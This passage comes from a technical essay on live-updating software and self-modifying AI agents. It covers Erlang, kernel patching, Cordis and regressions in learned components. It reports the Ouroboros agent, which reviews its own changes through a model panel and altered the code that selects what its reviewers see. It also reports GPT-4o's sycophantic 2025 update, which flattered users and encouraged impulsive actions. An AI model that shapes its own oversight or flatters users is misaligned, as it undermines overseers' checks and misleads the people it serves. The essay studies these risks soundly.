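Here `loop()` calls the version the process is already running, while `m:loop()` calls the most recently loaded one. The programmer chooses the update point by where they put the `m:loop()` call, usually at the top of the loop, where updates worked best in the server experiments.

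If someone loads a third version, the system removes the oldest one and kills any process still using it. *How does code:purge/1 know to kill processes?* (Eriksson, 2016) explains that this includes any process whose stack still holds an unfinished call from the old module. Activeness safety inspects the stack in much the same way, but it delays the update until the call finishes, whereas Erlang kills the process. The inspection can miss an old function that a process has stored in a shared table, and a later call to that function then fails.

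The two-version limit would be a bigger problem for an agent that changes itself often. Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool is waiting for a manager's approval when the agent installs a second version of the tool on Friday and a third on Saturday. Under Erlang's rule, installing the third version would kill the waiting payment. The harness could block the third version until the approval arrives, or keep more than two versions running, in which case all of them may write to the same ledger.

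Erlang programs use supervisors, which are processes that monitor other processes. When a process is killed, its supervisor usually starts a replacement from a fresh state under the current code. But supervisors limit how many restarts they attempt in a given period. Rascão, in *Automatic release upgrades in Erlang*, warns that removing old code can push a supervisor past this limit. The supervisor then stops attempting restarts and shuts down its other processes too.

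### Conversion or restart

Changing the format of a process's state requires more than loading a new module. Learn You Some Erlang's *Leveling Up in The Process Quest* points out that a request may arrive after the new code has loaded but before the process has converted its state, so that new code runs on old data. OTP prevents this by suspending the affected processes. Erlang/OTP's *Release Handling* explains that each suspended process converts its state and switches to the new module, after which the system removes the old version and resumes the process.

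The conversion happens in a function called `code_change`, which the programmer writes. In an example from Erlang/OTP's *Appup Cookbook*, a server hands out communication channels and keeps a record of the free ones. The new version also counts the channel requests so far. With the variables renamed, the conversion is:

```erlang
code_change({down, _}, {Channels, _Count}, _) -> {ok, Channels};
code_change(_, Channels, _)                   -> {ok, {Channels, 0}}.
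```

The first line handles a downgrade and the second an upgrade. After an upgrade the counter starts at zero and leaves out earlier requests, because the old state never recorded them. The ledger's currency was missing for the same reason. A downgrade followed by another upgrade would reset the count again. These resets are harmless only if everyone who reads the counter knows when the count began.

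In an upgrade, a module that calls a new function has to load after the module that provides it, and a downgrade has to reverse that order. According to the Erlang/OTP documentation, circular dependencies can leave no safe order, and requests to suspended processes may time out. The documentation recommends changing code in small steps and keeping each step compatible with the previous one.

If an installation fails, the system reboots with the old release. If it succeeds, the new release stays provisional until the operator makes it permanent, and any reboot before then brings back the old one. As a safeguard, an Erlang module can name a function that must succeed before the module takes over. Before version 19, if that function failed, the system was left with no reachable version of the module. Now the previous version stays in place.

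Many practitioners advise against live upgrades when a restart will do. Learn You Some Erlang recommends rolling upgrades, in which operators restart machines one at a time while the others keep serving, and treats live upgrades as a last resort. HexDocs' *Upgrades and Downgrades*, the documentation for a release tool, calls rolling releases "almost always simpler". Underjord's *pushing ever more annoying ideas* lists the work live upgrades require, including writing and testing conversions, versioning internal interfaces and coping with updated libraries. Even Erlang/OTP must restart the whole runtime to upgrade its core applications.

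Rascão takes the other side, arguing for live upgrades in his talk *Let's make release upgrades great again!* He drew on his work as technical lead for the servers of a mobile game with 18 million daily players. Neither side gives failure rates, so this is a disagreement between experienced people about whether the extra work is worthwhile.

A rolling restart suits services whose users can reconnect to another machine. An agent halfway through a long task can be restarted this way only if the harness can save the conversation and load it on another machine. Building that capability is already most of the work of supporting live updates.

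### Security patches for the Linux kernel

Restarting an operating system kernel stops everything running on the machine, so administrators tend to put off security fixes that require a restart. Ksplice installs such fixes in a running Linux kernel. It compares the compiled kernel with and without the fix, loads the functions that differ, and redirects calls from the old functions to the new ones.

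Arnold and Kaashoek (2009) tested Ksplice on 64 significant security patches from three years of Linux development. Of these, 56 (88%) needed no new code. The other eight needed about 17 lines of hand-written code each, or about 136 lines in total.

The eight patches were harder to apply because they changed the meaning of the kernel's long-lived data structures. Ksplice needs no extra code for a patch that leaves that meaning unchanged, such as one that adds a missing check on an input. But if a patch adds a field to a kind of record that already has thousands of copies in memory, a programmer has to decide what value the field should have in those copies. An earlier version of Ksplice, which Arnold described in another paper, excluded such patches, which made up eight of the 50 in that study. LWN, a Linux news site, later reported that new techniques made it possible to apply them, with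 extra effort from whoever prepared the patch.

The 88% figure applies to security fixes, which tend to be small. A full kernel release adds features and rearranges data much more freely, so a smaller share of its changes could probably be applied without conversion code.

Two later systems, Red Hat's kpatch and SUSE's kGraft, led to livepatch, which is now part of Linux. Livepatch switches each thread to the new code when the thread's stack contains none of the changed functions or when the thread leaves the kernel. A thread that sleeps inside an old function can therefore delay the update for a long time. Programmers can add a field without enlarging existing records by storing its values in a separate table. Livepatch can't replace functions that the kernel's tracing system can't intercept, and patching code that ran only at startup doesn't change what that code already did.

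Live patching can go on for years. Oracle, which now sells Ksplice, reported in *5 things you may not know about ksplice* that it was supporting kernels almost eight years old, the oldest of which had received more than 700 fixes. This takes a great deal of labour. Oracle was supporting about 5,000 kernel builds at a time, and in one series each new fix had to work with up to 118 source releases. On its product page, Oracle promises live updates only for selected critical components. These figures come from the vendor and don't include how often an update failed.

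An agent's harness could use the distinction that makes most kernel fixes easy. It could install a change during a task if the change doesn't alter the meaning of stored data, and require a tested conversion otherwise. Someone would still have to judge whether the meaning has changed, because the data's format may not show it. For example, the thermostat that switched from Fahrenheit to Celsius stored a single number before and after the switch.

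### Undoing a component's effects

Erlang and Ksplice keep a program's existing state when they update it. Cordis instead removes the old component and its effects, then starts the new one from scratch. Shi and colleagues at Peking University and DeepSeek designed Cordis partly for agents that rewrite their own harnesses.

Each time a component changes its surroundings through Cordis, it also supplies an inverse, a function that reverses the change. If the component registers a command, the inverse removes the command. If it opens a connection, the inverse closes it. After $n$ changes with inverses $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, removing the component runs

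$$g_1 \circ g_2 \circ \cdots \circ g_n,$$

starting with $g_n$, so Cordis undoes the latest change first. The programmer writes an inverse only for each basic operation, and Cordis assembles the rest.

Components also declare what they provide and what they need. Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool needs the ledger, and the agent replaces the ledger. Cordis proceeds as follows:

1. It marks the old ledger as unloading. The ledger no longer counts as available, but it still works.
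2. It finds that the payment tool has lost something it needs, and shuts the tool down. While running its inverses, the payment tool can still use the old ledger, for example to release a record it had locked.
3. When the payment tool is inactive, Cordis runs the ledger's own inverses.
4. It starts the new ledger, and then starts the payment tool again with the new ledger.

This order keeps the ledger available until the payment tool has cleaned up. It doesn't ensure that the change happens at a good time, so the payment tool's author must still make the shutdown wait for any payment in progress.

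Shi and colleagues prove that once such changes settle, the system is in a state equivalent to the one it would have reached by loading the final set of components at the start. This is close to the reachability standard, applied to a whole collection of components. The proof excludes components that failed to start. It also assumes that each inverse really reverses its effect and that different components' effects don't interfere, and Cordis checks neither assumption.

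A hypothetical example shows why the second condition is needed. A spending limit starts at 5. Component A raises it to 10 and supplies the inverse "set it back to 5". Component B then raises it to 20 and supplies the inverse "set it back to 10". If Cordis removes A first, the limit drops to 5 while B is still running. If it then removes B, the limit rises to 10, although neither component remains. Each inverse was correct when supplied. The spending-limit service could avoid the problem by storing each component's request separately and using the highest one still in force.

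When source files change, Cordis finds every component that depends on them, backs up the old modules, and replaces the affected components one after another. If a new module fails to import, for instance because of a syntax error, Cordis restores the old modules and restarts all the affected components from them, including any it had already replaced, so the system never stays half-updated.

This rollback restores the old code but not the data it held in memory. Cordis shuts down each old component before importing its replacement, so that data is lost even if the reload fails. BoxBox and PROTEOS, described earlier, kept the old version waiting until the new one had taken over its state. Cordis also rolls back only after an error, so a new ledger that loads normally but labels every record "EUR" would stay in place.

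The main evidence from practice comes from Koishi, a chatbot framework built on Cordis. In four years, its community has contributed more than 4,000 plugins, mostly written by authors who don't coordinate. Operators routinely disable a plugin or switch the storage system without restarting the rest. A plugin whose dependency is missing stays inactive until the dependency appears.

Shi and colleagues call this evidence of existence and adoption. It comes from one community using one programming language, with no comparison group or measurement of overhead. Koishi runs version 3 of Cordis, while the paper describes version 4, which has the same basic model but a redesigned loader. People wrote and installed the plugins, and a test with an agent that rewrites its own harness remains future work.

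### Memory and interfaces after a reload

A component that needs to keep data across a reload has to store it in another component that lasts longer. In the invoice agent, a separate storage component would hold the 120 entries, and the ledger would read and write them there. Replacing the ledger then leaves the entries untouched but doesn't convert them to the new format. Shi and colleagues leave built-in conversion for later work.

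When one component is replaced while another keeps running, the two can also become incompatible. Cordis connects components by name, so a payment tool that needs "ledger" will accept any component that provides something called "ledger". The name still matches even if the provider's author changes its functions or their behaviour. Shi and colleagues call this interface drift, and say that it can cause type errors, missing functions or a silent change in behaviour. Two unrelated components can also use the same name by accident.

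Erlang programmers face the same problem. Learn You Some Erlang describes a server whose new version expects a different kind of message. The new module loads successfully, but errors begin when old-style messages arrive.

Including the name of the package that defines an interface in the component's name prevents accidental matches, but the interface can still change while the name stays the same. Cordis currently has each component state which versions of its dependencies it accepts, and a package manager checks this during installation. This check can miss incompatibilities because authors can change a component's behaviour without changing its version number. A system could instead compare the interfaces themselves, but this becomes difficult once an interface includes promises about behaviour, and for some type systems no algorithm can determine compatibility in every case.

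An agent that writes a component during a task may not give it a version number. The harness could generate one from the component's contents, which would show that the component had changed but not whether the change was compatible.

### Payments that cannot be undone

No inverse operation can recall a message after it has left the system. Shi and colleagues divide an external operation into two stages. The component first acquires access, for example by opening a connection to a bank, and can undo this by closing the connection. It then sends something through the connection, such as a payment, which closing the connection doesn't reverse.

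One remedy is output commit, in which a system holds back each message until the state that produced it can no longer be rolled back. Suppose the invoice agent has just installed a new harness that stays provisional for 30 minutes. During that time, the agent puts payment orders in an outbox instead of sending them to the bank. If the new version is still in place after 30 minutes, the harness releases the orders. If the harness rolls back, it deletes them, and the restored version decides again which invoices to pay.

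Holding every payment back until the new version is permanent protects against paying the same invoice twice after a rollback, but an invoice due that afternoon could be late. The agent also can't do anything that depends on the bank's reply, such as recording a confirmation number. And if the fault shows up only when a payment reaches the bank, the delay will hide it until the new version is permanent.

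The other remedy is compensation, a later action that makes up for the first one. If the agent has paid the wrong supplier, it can request a refund. Compensations run in reverse order, like inverses, so an agent that paid a deposit and then placed an order would cancel the order before asking for the deposit back. But the result is only as close to the original state as the application requires. If the agent pays a £1,000 invoice when a pound costs €1.15 and gets the refund when a pound is worth €1.12, the company spends €1,150 and gets back €1,120. Someone has to decide whether the payment counts as undone despite the €30 loss.

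The proofs behind Cordis don't automatically cover compensation, because they assume a stricter definition of equivalent states. Some actions also can't be compensated for. If the agent emails one supplier's bank details to another, no later action can make the recipient forget them, so the harness would have to stop the email before it is sent.

### An agent that submits its changes for review

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that changes its own core software while dealing with the public. Its longest documented deployment, Hope, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026. In that time, Hope had communicated with about 3,600 people by voice, email, chat and social media, and had made 1,085 commits (saved changes) to its own software, almost seven a day. People can suggest improvements, but the agent decides which to pursue.

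Each proposed change goes through automatic checks and then to a panel of language models that can block it. The system takes a fingerprint of the change before the review and compares it afterwards, so the agent can't get one change approved and commit another. A separate supervisor handles startup and an emergency stop, and an external limit caps spending. BoxBox's kernel is also outside the software that the agent can edit.

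One change followed complaints that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice. The agent found the cause and added a check that blocks exact duplicates. The check can't withdraw duplicates that were already sent.

Another change affected how the agent reviews its own software. Some reviews were failing because they included more code than the model could read at once, so the agent replaced the method for selecting files with one that favours files on which many others depend. The agent therefore wrote part of the code that determines what a reviewer sees, and a poor selection could leave out the file that a change would break.

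The panel recently blocked 63.5% of attempted changes, so review wasn't a formality. Its accuracy is unclear because Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many blocked changes were sound or how many accepted ones caused harm. They acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots and that they followed a single deployment. They recorded no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown.

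Ouroboros also scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The agent couldn't change its core software during that test, so the score measures the quality of one fixed version. Accepted changes generally take effect in later work, and the deployment record contains little evidence about replacing a part during a task.

A change is easier to review when it isn't supposed to alter what the software does. Self-designing software uses such changes. It chooses among several versions of a part that should all do the same job, such as different ways of sorting a list or deciding what to drop from a cache. The system swaps them while it runs, measures speed or energy use, and learns which combination suits the current workload. A poor choice should reduce performance without causing errors, because every version must pass the same tests.

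The swap can still go wrong because testing each combination from a fresh start doesn't cover the mixed states that can arise when one combination replaces another during a run. The programming language Dana has rules that make such states hard to create. Tests may also miss a difference between the old and new components that affects another component. For example, if invoices 140 and 155 both score 0.7, two correct sorting methods could put them in opposite orders. If there is only enough money left for one payment, the swap would then change which supplier gets paid.

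## Why a learned component has no fixed specification

Anyone can state what a sorted list is, but nobody has written a comparable statement for the urgency scorer. The argument that this weakens the checks used in DSU has four steps:

1. People train a component when they can't write down the rule it should follow. Examples and a score then take the place of a specification.
2. The component's type places almost no limit on its behaviour.
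3. Neighbouring parts adapt to its particular errors, so an improvement can break them.
4. When an agent replaces the model that judges its work, the standard for judging the replacement may change as well.

No step holds for every learned component, and some apply to ordinary code too.

### Examples in place of a rule

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) contrasts a system that writes captions for images with a program that computes taxes. Engineers can divide the tax program into parts, state what each part should compute, and use those statements to work out what the whole program will do. They have no clear statement of what each model in the captioning system should produce.

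Training data and an accuracy score don't determine which inputs a learned component gets right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Each classifier was right on 78.3% of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images, correct errors on another 5.2%, and leave the overall accuracy unchanged.

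A learned component can still have a specification when nobody can write reliable rules for producing its output. Suppose the invoice agent also uses a trained model to read due dates from scanned invoices. Nobody could write reliable rules for turning pixels into a date, but the correct output is simply the date printed on the invoice, and any other output fails to meet the specification. An update that halves the model's errors may still misread some invoices that the old version read correctly, but anyone with the invoice can see which version is wrong.

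The urgency scorer is harder to specify than the date reader. Accountants would agree that an invoice due today is urgent. They might disagree about one due on Friday from a supplier that has threatened to stop deliveries, and none of them could say whether its score should be 0.72 or 0.78. Many parts of an agent fall between the date reader and the scorer. For example, a person can check a contract summary for false statements, but whether it includes everything important is a matter of judgement.

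### The same type, a different job

Types describe little of what ordinary code does, too. In the first example of a patch, the function `f` kept its type when it changed from adding to multiplying. But a programmer can write a specification of what ordinary code should do, whereas for a learned component the type may be the only exact description available.

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, measured how much a component's behaviour can change while its interface stays fixed. In one of their systems, a model writes a search query, a fixed search tool fetches a passage from Wikipedia, and a second model, the reader, uses the passage to answer a yes-or-no question. They trained both models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers, and accuracy rose. They then gave the reader altered passages that implied the opposite answer. One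 passage placed Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California, which changed the answer to whether it is in the same state as Mount Tamalpais from yes to no.

The reader followed the altered evidence 86% of the time before the training and 54% afterwards. A reader that ignored the passages entirely would have scored about 51%. After the training, the reader still took a question and a passage and returned yes or no, but it had largely stopped using the passages and was answering from what it had learned in training. In the invoice agent, a reader like this might return a supplier's old bank details after the supplier had sent new ones.

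Their other system had one model split a question into sub-questions for a weaker model to answer. After training, 60% of the sub-questions contained the final answer, up from 14%. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the assigned role, 86% of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

Stricter interface checks do catch some changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One version wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. A harness that tried to parse these results would detect both problems, but it would not detect a reader that ignored its passages.

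### A more accurate scorer that costs more

Suppose 80 invoices remain when the agent swaps its urgency scorer. Twenty of them are urgent, meaning that the supplier will charge a €40 late fee unless the company pays today. Paying any of the other 60 today also costs €40, in overdraft interest. The harness still pays at once above 0.8, and the rest wait until tomorrow. The two scorers, which have the same type, divide the invoices as follows:

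| Score | Old scorer: invoices | Of these, urgent | New scorer: invoices | Of these, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 13 |
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 56 | 1 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the invoice is urgent, the old scorer is right about 66 of the 80 invoices (82.5%) and the new one about 74 (92.5%). The new scorer is also better calibrated. When a scorer is well calibrated, about 70% of the invoices it scores at 0.7 are urgent. In the middle band, 13 of the new scorer's 18 invoices are urgent (72%), compared with two of the old scorer's ten (20%). A developer would have good reason to approve the update. The update is also valid in Gupta's sense, since the scorer keeps no state from one invoice to the next.

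| Scorer | Threshold | Urgent invoices held back | Other invoices paid early | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | €320 |
| Old | 0.5 | 2 | 12 | €560 |
| New | 0.8 | 14 | 0 | €560 |
| New | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | €240 |

With the threshold still at 0.8, the harness holds back 14 urgent invoices instead of four, and the cost rises from €320 to €560. The new scorer would be cheaper than the old one if someone lowered the threshold to 0.5. Whoever chose 0.8 was compensating for the old scorer giving high scores too often, but the harness doesn't record that reason.

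Something similar happens in ordinary software when a repair to one component exposes a bug in another. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* points out that the second bug was already there, and the specifications show which component is at fault. Blame for the late fees is harder to assign, because the scorer improved and 0.8 was the better threshold until the swap.

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this kind of change a self-defeating improvement if the harm remains after the dependent models are retrained. They found examples in a vision system of the sort used in self-driving cars, where one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images and other models use those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A better distance model cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Yet precision fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for one car detector and from 34.4 to 27.6 for one pedestrian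 detector, even though both had been retrained on the new model's output.

The likely causes were different for cars and pedestrians. The new distance model was more accurate for nearby points but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars were far away. The pedestrian test covered only those within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose data had become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its precision from 30.5 to 34.2. Retraining alone was therefore not enough, because someone also had to work out which data to use.

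Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a model's outputs so that the components around it can rely on something steadier. The company could require every urgency scorer to return the probability that waiting will lead to a late fee. Because the two mistakes cost the same, the harness should pay an invoice today whenever that probability exceeds 0.5, and this rule would still apply if the scorer changed. But calibration is a property of averages. Since 20 of the 80 invoices are urgent, a scorer that gave all of them 0.25 would be perfectly calibrated, yet the harness would pay none of them today, at a cost of €800.

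### Old answers that fail under a better average

People adapt to a component's errors too. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting its predictions for those patients, although they have become unreliable.

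Bansal and colleagues call an update from $h_1$ to $h_2$ compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was:

$$\forall x:\quad h_1 \text{ is right on } x \;\Rightarrow\; h_2 \text{ is right on } x.$$

One experiment tested the effect of compatibility in a game. Players judged whether objects were defective, with help from an assistant that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a wrong answer cost four times as much as a right one earned, so players had to learn where the assistant failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85%. Players earned more if the update introduced no new errors, but if it introduced new ones, they earned less than players whose assistant had not changed.

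An average can't reveal this kind of harm. Let $b$ be the share of cases that only the old version gets right, and $c$ the share that only the new version gets right. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = c - b.$$

A gain of two points could mean that $c$ is 2% and $b$ is zero, or that $c$ is 14% and $b$ is 12%. Sheng and Lu (2026) found something close to the second case in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. When they replaced the small open model Qwen2.5 with its successor, Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions rose by 2.1 points. The new model got 365 of the old model's 1,245 correct answers wrong, so it must have correctly answered about 428 questions that the old model had missed.

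Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, since the losses were concentrated among answers the old model gave with low confidence. Two other studies reduced the role of luck by asking each question many times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked 2,000 questions ten times each. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three versions of OpenAI's GPT, asking each question 50 times. They counted a question as worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

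| Study | Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Cases that got worse | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and Lu | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Exam questions | +2.1 | 29.3% | Questions the old model got right |
| Cacioli | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Exam questions | +1.6 | 28% | Questions with room to change |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level questions | +2.3 | 5.0% | All questions |
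| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 6.0% | All questions |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 8.3% | All questions |

Much of the spread comes from the different denominators. As a share of all questions, Sheng and Lu's figure is 12%, and Cacioli's is roughly 9%. The GPT results are unlikely to be due to chance, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no question that met their criteria. But they chose tests on which the models still had room to improve or decline, so the rate in everyday work could be lower.

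The next GPT update, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score for following instructions by 3.9 points. When the graders overlooked small formatting faults, the loss shrank to 0.04 points. The full loss would affect an agent that parses its model's output strictly, but a more tolerant parser would avoid nearly all of it. An interface check can detect this kind of regression (a case that worked before the update and fails after it), but it can't detect a wrong answer in the right format.

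An agent would benefit from knowing which of its correct answers an update would break. Sheng and Lu tried to predict this from the models' confidence and from differences between the two versions. On exam questions, the new model's confidence worked fairly well if they already knew which answers the old model had got right. Given one lost answer and one kept answer, it ranked the lost one as riskier 82–85% of the time. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. In three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, even though they had chosen the warning signal for each trial with hindsight.

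Developers can reduce regressions during training. Yan and colleagues penalised a new image classifier for departing from the old one, with an extra penalty on images that the old one had classified correctly. The share of images that the old classifier got right and the new one got wrong fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. This method uses the old model's correct answers as a partial specification for the new one. It requires labelled examples to identify those answers, and a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't retrain it this way.

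### Prompts fitted to one model

A prompt is also a neighbouring part, and developers adjust it until it works with a particular model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its authors' company, Tursio, whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries. The software was built on GPT-4-32k, and its prompts passed every test with that model. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview.

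Tursio's old prompts left out part of what the software was supposed to do, and the software relied on the old model to infer it. For example, a question about how a figure changed "over time" needs results in date order, but GPT-4.1 tended not to sort them unless the prompt included an instruction to do so. OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules.

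The developers rewrote the prompts with an exact output format, worked examples and an instruction to infer columns the user had not named. GPT-4.1 then passed every test. Both perfect scores are slightly inflated because the developers had used the tests to fit each set of prompts to its model. Tripathi and colleagues recognise that they can't tell from the existing tests whether the software is ready for a new model, and they assembled 110 further questions from customers' real workloads. The failure rate for customers is also unclear, since each query triggers an average of 33 model calls.

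Tursio could not avoid the change by keeping the old model. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k and three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview. An agent that runs on a hosted language model may have to accept an update on the provider's schedule, even during a long task.

### When the judge changes as well

Agents often use their own language model to judge results, as BoxBox does in its reviews. If an agent replaces that model, the new one may apply the same reviewing instructions differently.

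Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured this with models that grade search results. Each model graded how well a passage answered a query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with those of human assessors. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model version.

Whether updating from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini improved agreement with the human grades depended on the prompt. With one prompt, the update cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries. With another, which breaks the judgement into a list of smaller questions, it raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

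Over two sets of queries, 28% of the grades under the first prompt went from right to wrong. This must be a share of all grades, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades, which would be too few to explain the fall in agreement. The newer model therefore got nearly half of the older model's correct grades wrong. Smaller updates caused far fewer of these errors, with the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turning only 2.3% of grades from right to wrong.

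Suppose the invoice agent's model reviews 100 past payments and approves 70, and after an upgrade the new model reviews the same payments and approves 85. If the harness compares the two totals, it will record a 15-point improvement, although the payments are the same. This problem is simpler than trusting a successor's reasoning, because it concerns a comparison that has already gone wrong, and its remedies are simpler too. The harness can have one model judge both sets of results, or count late fees, which don't depend on any model's output. Yu and colleagues could detect the drift because the human grades stayed fixed. The fourth step of the argument therefore applies only where the agent has no such outside standard or doesn't use it.

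### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Its interface had not changed, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it got through the release process:

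| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

The process also included safety evaluations, but the ones that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI trusted the favourable measurements over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

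The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with users also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. Since the model had been trained partly to win users' approval, the trial was badly suited to detecting that it had become too agreeable.

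This update shows that a standard can shift along with a model even when people, rather than the model itself, approve the replacement. The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the previous version and users noticed the problem quickly, but an agent that pays invoices overnight may have nobody watching it.

### Unwritten specifications, proofs and published rules

Defenders of the DSU approach can reply that ordinary software often lacks a full specification too. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* accepts that most specifications are informal or unwritten, but argues that developers can still supply one when they need it. The ledger's currency field was an example.

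An accountant could also partly specify the scorer. If two invoices are identical except that one is due today and the other next month, the first should score higher. The company can specify an outcome for the whole task, such as no late fees, without specifying the scorer. The difference between ordinary and learned components is therefore one of degree. But these specifications don't settle the middling cases, which were the ones the harness delayed, and the company learns of an outcome such as a late fee only after the decision.

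Another reply is that mathematicians can prove narrow properties of a trained network. Suppose a very small scorer computes

$$s = \min\bigl(1,\; 0.3 + 0.2\max(0,\, 2d - a)\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the number of months an invoice is overdue and $a$ is its amount in units of €10,000. The company wants every invoice of up to €10,000 that is two to three months overdue to score above 0.8. In that range, $2d$ lies between 4 and 6 and $a$ between 0 and 1, so $2d - a$ is at least 3 and $s$ is at least $0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$. The proof covers every such invoice, including those that nobody has tested. A verification program can pass ranges through a larger network layer by layer in the same way, and the harness could require a fresh proof before each swap.

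Such a proof is stronger than any test, but it covers only the property someone has written down. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the program may fail to prove a true property, and exact methods become very slow on large networks. The property also has to be a condition on the network's inputs, and no simple formula over the words of an email identifies a supplier that has threatened to stop deliveries. If the 14 delayed invoices were not yet overdue, the new scorer could satisfy the proved property and still cause the same late fees.

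Developers now also publish written specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI's, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went out. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that it has a whole section on the subject. Because the Model Spec was a standard independent of the weights, Adler and OpenAI could both call the update's sycophancy a fault rather than a matter of taste.

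But the document did not stop the release. *Specifications* (2024) defines a specification as a description of what a component should do and how to verify its outputs. OpenAI had described what the model should do about sycophancy but had no way to verify its outputs against that description. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, and wrote that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own".

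Written rules also leave questions of degree open. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, noted that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects, and that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Someone has to decide how much support is too much, and if a model decides, the answer may change with the next version. The invoice agent's owners could write "pay promptly, but avoid borrowing". Once the late fees arrived, an accountant could use that rule to show that the scorer swap had gone wrong, but the harness could not use it to decide whether to pay an invoice with a score of 0.7.

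## Acceptance tests that work without a full specification

When nobody can write a full specification, engineers can still base an acceptance test on partial knowledge, of which there are four main kinds.

| Test | Reason to accept a change | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred behaviour | The new component keeps the properties that this system has relied on | A representative record of use |
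| Replay | The change improves a failed case and harms no protected one | Recorded cases and a way to score them |
| Safety envelope | A trusted fallback could still take over | A list of unsafe states and a proven fallback |
| Statistical acceptance | The average score is reliably higher | A meaningful score and enough fresh cases |

### Properties inferred from use

In *Early Identification of Incompatibilities in Multi-component Upgrades*, McCamant and Ernst derive a partial specification from the old component's observed behavior. The tool Daikon records a program's calls to the component and lists simple properties that held every time, such as "the argument was even". The supplier of the new version runs Daikon on its own tests. A theorem prover compares the two lists before anyone installs the update.

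For a single function, let $U$ be the properties of the inputs this program has sent, and $U'$ the properties of the results it has received. Let $C$ and $C'$ be the corresponding properties from the supplier's tests of the new version. The update passes if

$$U \Rightarrow C \quad\text{and}\quad (U \wedge C') \Rightarrow U'.$$

The first condition means that the supplier has tested the kind of input this program sends. The second means that the results will keep the properties that all results so far have had. In one of their examples, a component stores a number and later returns that number plus one. The program has only stored even numbers, so it has only received odd ones. The supplier's tests don't establish that results are odd, but adding one to an even number always gives an odd number, so the update passes.

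Whether an update is safe depends on the program as well as the component. If a new rounding function treats negative numbers differently, the update can be safe for a program that only rounds positive numbers and unsafe for one that rounds both.

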